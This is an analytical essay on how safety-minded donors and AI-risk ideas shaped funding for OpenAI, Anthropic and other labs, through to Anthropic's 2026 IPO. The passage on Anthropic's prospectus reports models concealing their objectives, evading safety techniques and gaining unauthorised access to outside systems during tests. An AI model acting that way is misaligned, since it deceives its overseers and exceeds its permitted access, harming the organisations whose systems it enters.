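In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy awarded it $30 million in three yearly payments. The foundation, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, feared advanced AI, yet the grant made it one of OpenAI's main donors. Musk, whose pledge had been the basis for the $1 billion in funding OpenAI announced, gave roughly $40 million in all.

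### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed a grant that OpenAI could spend as it liked, with Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joining OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

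Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to whoever might build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to do so. If such AI arrived within twenty years, the foundation reasoned, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. It also expected a partnership to make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

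Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records that the foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million over three years that October. OpenAI got eight times as much. The OpenAI grant is unusually good evidence for the founding claim, at least for the part about funding a laboratory. The donor funded a company that was building AI because it feared AI, and it published its reasons before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out.

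Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, but its judgement was still less independent than it might seem.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who followed the foundation's work, doubted that money was OpenAI's main gain from the grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if $30 million still did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI was instead getting the social backing of a leading safety donor. His argument is speculative, but engineers who worried about AI could now see that a foundation with the same worries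 supported OpenAI, an effect that would not appear in financial records.

### Was the grant a mistake?

Karnofsky later accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, all else being equal. People argued for years on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the grant had sped up AI progress.

One defender had reread the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute because it had already started in 2015. He thought that without the money, OpenAI would have sought investors before 2019 and set up its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

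A critic replied by comparing ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented odds, a laboratory with $40 million has a 33% chance of success, and another $30 million raises it to 51%. For a laboratory that already has $200 million, the same addition raises the chance only from 87% to 90%. The effect of the grant therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could count on.

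Open Philanthropy's defender pointed to the donors' pledges of up to $1 billion. But six months after the grant, Musk threatened to stop paying, so Open Philanthropy's money may have mattered more than the defender allowed. OpenAI's founders were already discussing a for-profit company, though, and would probably have gone to investors if donations had stopped. The grant most plausibly changed OpenAI's speed by a matter of months, but nobody can establish whether it sped OpenAI up or slowed it down.

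The results of the board seat are harder to defend. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, took his place and joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A forum participant recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't check the claim. Open Philanthropy had called the arrangement the main reason for the grant, but it did not leave safety-minded directors in control.

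### Anthropic's first investors

The competitor was Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led the team behind OpenAI's large language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI with his sister and several colleagues after a dispute with its leadership. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also held about 1% of DeepMind. Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. Salon reports that Tallinn himself contributed $25 million.

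In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors, led the round. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn puts FTX's investment at $500 million, about 70% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, and says its shares carried no votes. Months later FTX collapsed and police arrested Bankman-Fried on fraud charges.

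| When | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Microsoft |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Bankman-Fried and others |
| By June 2024 | OpenAI | $13 billion in total | Microsoft |
| By June 2024 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Amazon |

Safety-minded donors gave to OpenAI early, but the amount was relatively small. By 2024 Microsoft had put in more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy. People connected with the movement supplied most of Anthropic's first $704 million, and Amazon invested less than six times that sum. Both of Anthropic's early rounds closed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

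The rounds did, however, close after a capability demonstration. GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, and Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists it first among the team's past work. Neither round's announcement mentions extinction or catastrophe, and an investor with no interest in Yudkowsky could have read them and seen a strong engineering team seeking computing power. The investors who led the rounds had other reasons as well. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says his philanthropy is more needed in worlds where AI moves fast, which are presumably also the worlds where his shares do best. This makes sense as a hedge, but it benefits the world only if the investment adds less danger than the donations remove, and Tallinn admits he cannot be sure that it does.

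### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founders shared the premise of Altman's first email to Musk, that someone will build powerful AI anyway. They reasoned that people who care about safety should therefore be among the developers, and that studying how large models go wrong requires having large models. In 2021 Dario Amodei said the aim was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and the following year's announcement mentioned studying safety issues "at scale".

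He has also called for a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well and rivals copy its precautions. A commenter in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a forum thread about a 2024 model release, argued that Anthropic has to be a meaningful player before anybody will adopt its safety agenda, voluntarily or in law, and that this requires products people want. On this reasoning, competing on capability is part of the safety plan.

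The best evidence for the argument is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A philosopher's blog could not have had this influence, and a small non-profit probably could not have either.

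Some of the credit belongs to the British government, which asked the leading companies to outline such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The companies were therefore responding to a government as well as following a competitor. Critics also say that voluntary policies gave companies an excuse to put off stricter rules. When California considered a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic lobbied against letting the state enforce it before any harm had happened.

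People were also confused about what Anthropic had promised. According to a LessWrong contributor who raised the matter with staff, Moskovitz sincerely believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees answered that this had been a strategic priority for a time but never a commitment. If Moskovitz, one of the first investors, misunderstood the plan, his investment is poor evidence that he approved of the race Anthropic later joined.

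### The end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model above a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. A board member wrote in favour of flexibility over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Under the new version, the company follows a published safety roadmap, issues risk reports and provides for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

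PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

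Anthropic can fairly claim to have been consistent, because it was founded on the argument that it had to stay near the front, and a promise to stop was always in tension with that. But its founding argument also included the prediction that a careful laboratory would make its rivals more careful, and according to Kaplan, the rivals' conduct made Anthropic less willing to bind itself. The case for founding such a laboratory depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. The pause pledge was one of the few parts of that safety margin that outsiders could have checked, by seeing whether the company stopped.

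The new reports and reviews may be more useful than a pledge that Anthropic might have broken under pressure anyway. But the reason for the change would apply equally to any future rule that makes the company lose its position, and every competitor can offer the same reason. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. Yudkowsky had long said the same, and concluded that the companies should not have started.

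### A movement argues about itself

In January 2025 Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, published the best-known indictment of AI risk advocacy, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that two decades of advocacy produced what the advocates feared, because they persuaded software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, funded several AI companies and then helped to staff them. From 2015 the leaders of AI laboratories spoke and recruited at effective altruism's main conferences, and he dates leading advocates' first public criticism of the laboratories to 2022.

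His strongest evidence is a 2013 conversation in which he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, why raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to build advanced AI. He writes that both already knew the objection and thought it plausible, and that neither argued that the benefits outweighed the risk. This is one man's recollection after twelve years, but it fits Bostrom's admission in 2011 that he had little more than a hope to set against the same worry.

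Landau-Taylor sometimes overstates his case. For instance, he calls Tallinn a "critical early investor" in DeepMind, although Tallinn joined only in the second round. He accuses the advocates of defeating their own purpose, but he doesn't share their fear of the result, because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He also thinks delay is worthless, because American institutions are getting worse and would handle the technology no better in ten years.

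The replies in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, mostly disputed that last point. Several people answered that they wanted time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates whatever happens to governments. One guessed that twenty years of spending on AI safety research and governance came to less than one year's budget at the physics laboratory CERN, about €1.2 billion. By that guess, Anthropic's first two funding rounds equaled more than half of everything the field had received. Another contributor doubted that even a century would be enough time for the technical work. If extra years would not help, speeding up AI did little harm. How serious the movement's mistake was therefore depends partly on whether more time would help solve alignment, a technical question on which its members disagree.

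A later LessWrong post criticised Anthropic from inside the movement. Its author, who had supported AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". The author mainly objects to what they did before Anthropic existed. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan and others published OpenAI's paper on the gains from larger models, and most of Anthropic's seven founders were among its authors. They then built GPT-3 and described how they had done it. They expected others to do the same soon, wanted to reach the most capable models first to make them safe, and hoped that using the available computers early would prevent a more sudden jump later. The post's author replies that these aims did not require them to publish their method.

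An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that he strongly disagreed with the post, that many of its factual claims were wrong, and that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he had agreed with it. Another reader argued more generally that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main result is that the people who do work on it worry less, with any slowdown a smaller effect. He asked how long a delay would make that worthwhile, and none of the critics gave him a number.

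Yudkowsky told a Times reporter, in a profile reprinted by DT Next, that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference". He wants the law to treat all the companies alike. The record of what he has said about his own influence is thinner than his critics suppose. LessWrong users describe him as admitting that he mainly got people interested in AI, helped DeepMind and OpenAI to exist, and made things dramatically worse by his own standards. One of them remembered such statements only vaguely, but more clearly recalled a tweet in which Yudkowsky blamed Musk for wrecking a period when everyone was getting along. That user thought Yudkowsky was too hard on himself. The user had expected AGI to come out of finance or a company like Google or Microsoft, and thought Yudkowsky had moved the world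 to a better path.

That defence is awkward because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer. The safety-minded founders had more influence over who runs the laboratories than over who funds them.

### Who leads, and when

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, makes the strongest causal claim, writing in Salon that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". That goes too far, because the big technology companies were already spending heavily on AI, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and its successors depend on.

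The claim that OpenAI sped up the arrival of products like ChatGPT is easier to defend. Google had the transformer but held back. The LessWrong critic, relying on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, notes that even after GPT-3 the head of Google's AI research could not persuade executives to spend much more on language models. Those executives declared an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. The critic guesses from this that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. Google's hesitation is evidence that nobody else was about to do the same thing at the same speed.

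Most of that effect came from people, and less of it from money. Open Philanthropy paid its general-support grant while Amodei's team went from the first GPT model towards GPT-3, so some of the grant presumably funded that work. But GPT-3 needed computing power on the scale that Microsoft's $1 billion provided. Open Philanthropy helped OpenAI reach the point where Microsoft would invest, though OpenAI could perhaps have got there another way.

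Tallinn says that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, possibly at a better price, as they funded other groups that left OpenAI. He thinks Amodei chose investors like him to keep the profit motive out of the company's early strategy. Tallinn has an interest in believing that others would have funded Anthropic, but he is also in a good position to know, and $124 million for the builders of GPT-3 does not sound like an investment that only a safety-minded donor would make.

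It is much harder to imagine an ordinary venture firm funding Anthropic's 2022 round before ChatGPT. Anthropic had about forty people and no product, and it raised $14.5 million per person, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who accepted non-voting shares. Without him, Anthropic would probably have survived as a smaller company, trained its large models later and depended sooner on a partner like Amazon. That would have changed which companies were near the front in 2023, but it would have had very little effect on ChatGPT's release date, since OpenAI released it without Anthropic's help.

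Musk now thinks the effect was larger. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reports a July 2026 interview in which he said that his backing of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he wanted to slow. He also praised Amodei as principled. Musk was preparing to appeal his court loss to Altman and runs a rival laboratory, so he had little to lose by praising Altman's competitor, but his admission also reflected badly on his own judgement.

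Early investors also gave Anthropic their implicit approval, which is harder to replace than money. The computer scientist Wei Dai, a long-standing figure in the movement, declined to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn hesitated for the same reason and talked to Yudkowsky and Soares before investing. He thinks, but is not sure, that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. For people who fear AI, the example of others with the same fear is a fairly persuasive reason to help build it. People from the movement have continued to join Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

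## How AGI and superintelligence entered company missions and fundraising

In June 2015, Altman told Musk privately that he wanted to create "the first general AI". Hardly any company used such words in public at the time. Ten years later Meta had a division called Superintelligence Labs, and in November 2026 Anthropic, which included "recursive self-improvement" in its plans, sold shares to the public. These terms came from a small group of people who wanted to build such machines or feared them, or in a few cases both.

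### Where the words came from

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The paper, often cited as an early warning, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It later adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected by 1998 that "survival" should have been "extinction".

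In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. He was worried about arms races, and the term attracted little notice. About five years later, Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays on machines with broad, humanlike abilities, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested the same phrase. They wanted to distinguish their goal from "narrow AI", programs that do one thing, such as play chess. The book came out in 2007, and Goertzel helped start a regular AGI conference the next year.

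Bostrom, a philosopher worried about AI's dangers, was using "superintelligence" in papers by 1998, and his 2014 book made the word familiar to executives. "AGI" spread mostly through people building AI, although Gubrud had used it in a warning before they adopted it. Some builders were worried too: Legg called AI his number one risk while running a company to build it. Using either word therefore doesn't commit a speaker to an opinion about the danger.

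### From "digital intelligence" to AGI

In its public announcement in December 2015, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. The founders wrote that human-level AI could help society enormously or do great damage if built or used incorrectly, and that it was hard to predict when it would arrive. They did not mention Altman's private ambition to be first.

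OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 was far more open. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Earlier definitions compared machines with minds or brains, but this one compares them with workers, so an investor can estimate what AGI would be worth. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and a little over half of world income goes to labour. A system that could do most of that work would compete for something like $30 trillion a year in labour income.

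OpenAI also worried in its 2018 Charter that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI before it did. At the time, those who talked about AGI still believed in it.

### The AGI clause

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when that had happened.

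The clause was meant to do roughly what DeepMind's ethics board was meant to do at Google, which was to keep the most powerful system out of the sole control of a company that answers to shareholders. It lasted longer than the ethics board, but the two companies kept changing what it meant:

- **2023:** In an undisclosed agreement that *The Information* reported in December 2024, the companies counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
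- **October 2025:** OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
- **February 2026:** The companies announced that the definition and the process had not changed.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

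Willison reads the April wording as ending the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion.

The $100 billion test has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI could have passed it with many kinds of ordinary software, while a system that did everything a person can do could have failed if it sold cheaply. Lawyers needed a measurable standard, which the Charter's definition did not provide.

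Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is rather poor evidence that Microsoft believed in AGI. By 2024 it had put in $13 billion on terms that would have cancelled its licence once OpenAI achieved AGI. An investor who was sure that AGI was a few years away should have paid very little for such a licence. Microsoft would still have had a capped claim on profits, and it may have expected to renegotiate, as it eventually did. But the deal makes most sense if Microsoft mainly wanted the products that would come before AGI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would rather see the world economy growing at 10%.

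### What the words do for a fundraiser

In 2019 Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had no idea how it would ever make revenue. He had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. People laughed, and he said that he really believed it. OpenAI also cautioned investors in its for-profit arm to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The warning implied that investors might lose everything, but also that the company might change the world so much that money would stop mattering. The 100-times cap on returns has a similar effect, because a cap that high is only needed if returns might exceed it.

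A large enough potential payoff can justify almost any valuation. If investors value a laboratory without a product at $32 billion and success would make it worth $100 billion, they need a 32% chance of success to break even, ignoring the wait for returns and any shares issued later. If success would make it worth $10 trillion, they need only a 0.32% chance. Investors can assess a 32% estimate by looking at how other start-ups have done, but nobody can tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% chance, so investors who accept the $10 trillion figure have little basis for disputing the valuation.

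Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. Sutskever had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and in June he founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called it the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, and wrote that its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. That was about $100 million per employee, roughly seven times what Anthropic raised per person in 2022. In April 2025 it raised a reported $2 billion more at the $32 billion valuation.

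DeepMind's third funding round had nearly failed because the company had no product or revenue plan. Sutskever told investors in advance that his company would have neither for some time, and he presented this as part of its appeal. A company with a distant goal can justify having no customers yet. It can also change its plans, and in November 2025 Sutskever said there was a case for releasing powerful AI gradually so that the world could see it.

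Investors could want a stake in SSI without sharing Ilya Sutskever's fears about AI. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested even though its co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in June 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error".

Investors in SSI may also have been backing Sutskever himself, one of the most accomplished researchers in the field. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and talked about AI that people could understand and customise, without mentioning superintelligence. In July it raised $2 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $12 billion, though like SSI it had no product. That was more than twice SSI's valuation in its own first round. Investors were paying more for AI companies in general by then, so two cases are weak evidence, but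 they don't suggest that the word "superintelligence" was worth billions, and having a famous founder from OpenAI was probably worth more.

### The word without the warning

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and was turning towards superintelligence. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". As models improved, "AGI" began to sound like something that might launch soon or arguably already had, so a company that wanted to describe a distant goal needed a more ambitious term.

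Mark Zuckerberg, who had dismissed fears about AI years earlier, adopted the term "superintelligence" in 2025. In June, after disappointing reviews of its Llama 4 model, Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a public letter in July, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, to help people reach their own goals. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns, but he did not cite extinction risk in making his case.

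The word was useful to Meta mainly for recruiting. The company had more than enough money but lacked researchers who thought it was a serious place to work on the hardest problems. Altman claimed that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If that is even roughly right, Meta could not rely on its mission in place of high pay, the way OpenAI partly had in 2015. Gross left SSI for Meta that summer.

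Microsoft followed in November 2025, soon after its revised deal with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI by itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He described this as practical technology that would stay under human control, with medicine among its first uses.

| Date | Text | Word for the goal | What the text does with the danger |
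|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's private plan | "First general AI" | Makes safety a "first-class requirement" |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announcement | "Digital intelligence" | Mentions great damage if misused |
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | AGI | Fears a race and promises to help a careful rival |
| June 2024 | SSI launch | "Safe superintelligence" | Makes safety part of the product |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg's letter | "Personal superintelligence" | Briefly notes "novel safety concerns" |
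| November 2025 | Microsoft's team | "Humanist superintelligence" | Promises control and limits |

As the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" spread, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) still referred to the danger in its name. But Meta and Microsoft could use "superintelligence," a word Bostrom had made famous for its dangers, as a label for a helpful assistant.

New companies have raised money in 2026 both with and without this vocabulary. In January, Ricursive Intelligence, started by two former Google researchers who had used AI to design chips, raised $300 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion. It wants AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI, and its name is a pun on recursive self-improvement, the old idea of a machine that improves itself. In March, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, although his views are about as far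 from Yudkowsky's as anyone's in the field. He objects to the term AGI and has called the fear that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously, but in 2024 he wrote that he disliked the term "AGI" because it had gathered too much science-fiction baggage and hype, and that he preferred "powerful AI". The use of terms like "AGI" is therefore a poor guide to who accepts the arguments about AI risk.

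### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. It published the prospectus on 26 October. Parekh (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* that OpenAI has also filed confidentially, but he now expects it to list next year, so investors cannot yet compare the two prospectuses.

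Anthropic warned in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes more specific warnings, including that misaligned models might undermine the safety research they increasingly carry out. The company also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline", because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

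Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of public offerings. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who himself fears that AI could cause human extinction, thinks they are too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because it wants to have a grand mission and still sound like a normal company. His criticism is fair, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the filing's "could pose" is a much weaker way of telling investors about that risk.

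Lawyers write the risk factors section of a prospectus largely to protect the company, because investors can sue if it omits an important risk. Anthropic would have had to include something about catastrophe even if it thought the subject would deter buyers, so the section can't show that the company was using danger to sell shares.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's, according to the chart that accompanies Mills's article. A long risk section does not necessarily reflect fear of catastrophe, since the one from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, runs to 50,400 words. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing.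 Most of Anthropic's risk section covers lawsuits, suppliers and other ordinary business risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose", the filing's term for developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic says it cannot assure anyone that it will achieve this purpose.

Counts from earnings calls are no better for this purpose. FactSet, a financial data firm, searches the calls of the large American companies in the S&P 500 for "AI", and in 2025 it found the term on more than half of them. This search doesn't distinguish a bank that mentions its chatbot from a company that plans to build superintelligence. Even a careful count of "AGI" would show only that the word had become common.

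The most important phrase in the prospectus is probably "recursive self-improvement". The idea descends from Good's machine that designs a better machine, and Yudkowsky used the phrase for years to explain how people could suddenly lose control of AI. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, writes that the phrase used to belong somewhere between LessWrong, Bostrom and "late-night existential panic", and that Anthropic is trying to bring it into its operating plan. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that a system able to build its own successor could bring enormous good but could also raise the risk of losing control. By October, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic was telling investors that recursive self-improvement was the core of its business and that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve it.

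The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has also changed meaning. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of the industry, argues that Anthropic has built a coding tool that speeds up people's work, and that AGI is harder and will need new ideas. He may be underrating a company whose models now write a large share of its code, but he has found a real ambiguity. An investor can take the phrase to mean cheaper programming, while a reader of Yudkowsky takes it to mean the start of an intelligence explosion.

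### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had increased the number on sale and priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it set nine days earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion, but later gave up some of the gain.

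Buyers of Anthropic's shares had far more financial evidence to judge by than SSI's investors did in 2024. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million after a profit the quarter before. An investor could buy the shares because of this revenue growth, without believing that AGI was coming.

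The share price still depends on very large future growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that AI will add a cumulative $22.5 trillion to the world economy through 2031, and says the figure is probably too low. People who doubt that AI will keep improving quickly have good reason to avoid the shares. Those who expect it to improve but not to escape control can still buy them, and the share price can't be used to tell these buyers from those who also fear extinction.

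On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him promising not to bend to business or political pressure. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders could not force him to hurry. Anyone who took both the warning and the promise literally would have expected long and expensive delays at a company with $70 billion of payments due within a year. Investors still paid 34% above the offer price at the opening, which suggests that many of them either expected no such delays or had not thought much about them.

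## Capability demonstrations as the rival explanation for investment

The main rival to the claim that AI risk advocacy drew money into AI is that most of the money came from people who could see results. On this account, they invested because AI systems worked, or because a competitor's systems worked better than their own, and arguments about extinction made no difference to them. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in 2026, for example, could look up billions of dollars of revenue, whereas DeepMind had no working system to show Thiel when he backed it in 2010.

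Microsoft is the best-documented case for testing this explanation. It became OpenAI's largest backer, and *Musk v. Altman* and the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google have made its executives' emails public. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support a complaint about money and control, so the released emails may overstate how much those subjects concerned Microsoft.

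### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

Nadella first took an interest in OpenAI because of Amazon. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, he saw that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was trying to catch up with Amazon's. By the following summer Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Microsoft won the contract by offering $60 million worth for the same price. In an internal presentation, Microsoft justified the offer partly by the "halo effect" it would have for Azure.

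Microsoft's discount to OpenAI was worth $50 million at list prices, more than the $30 million Open Philanthropy granted the following March or the roughly $40 million Musk gave in total. Microsoft expected to lose only about $15 million over three years, however. Still, one of OpenAI's largest early subsidies came from a company that wanted publicity for its servers, which weakens the idea that only people who feared AI would fund it before it worked.

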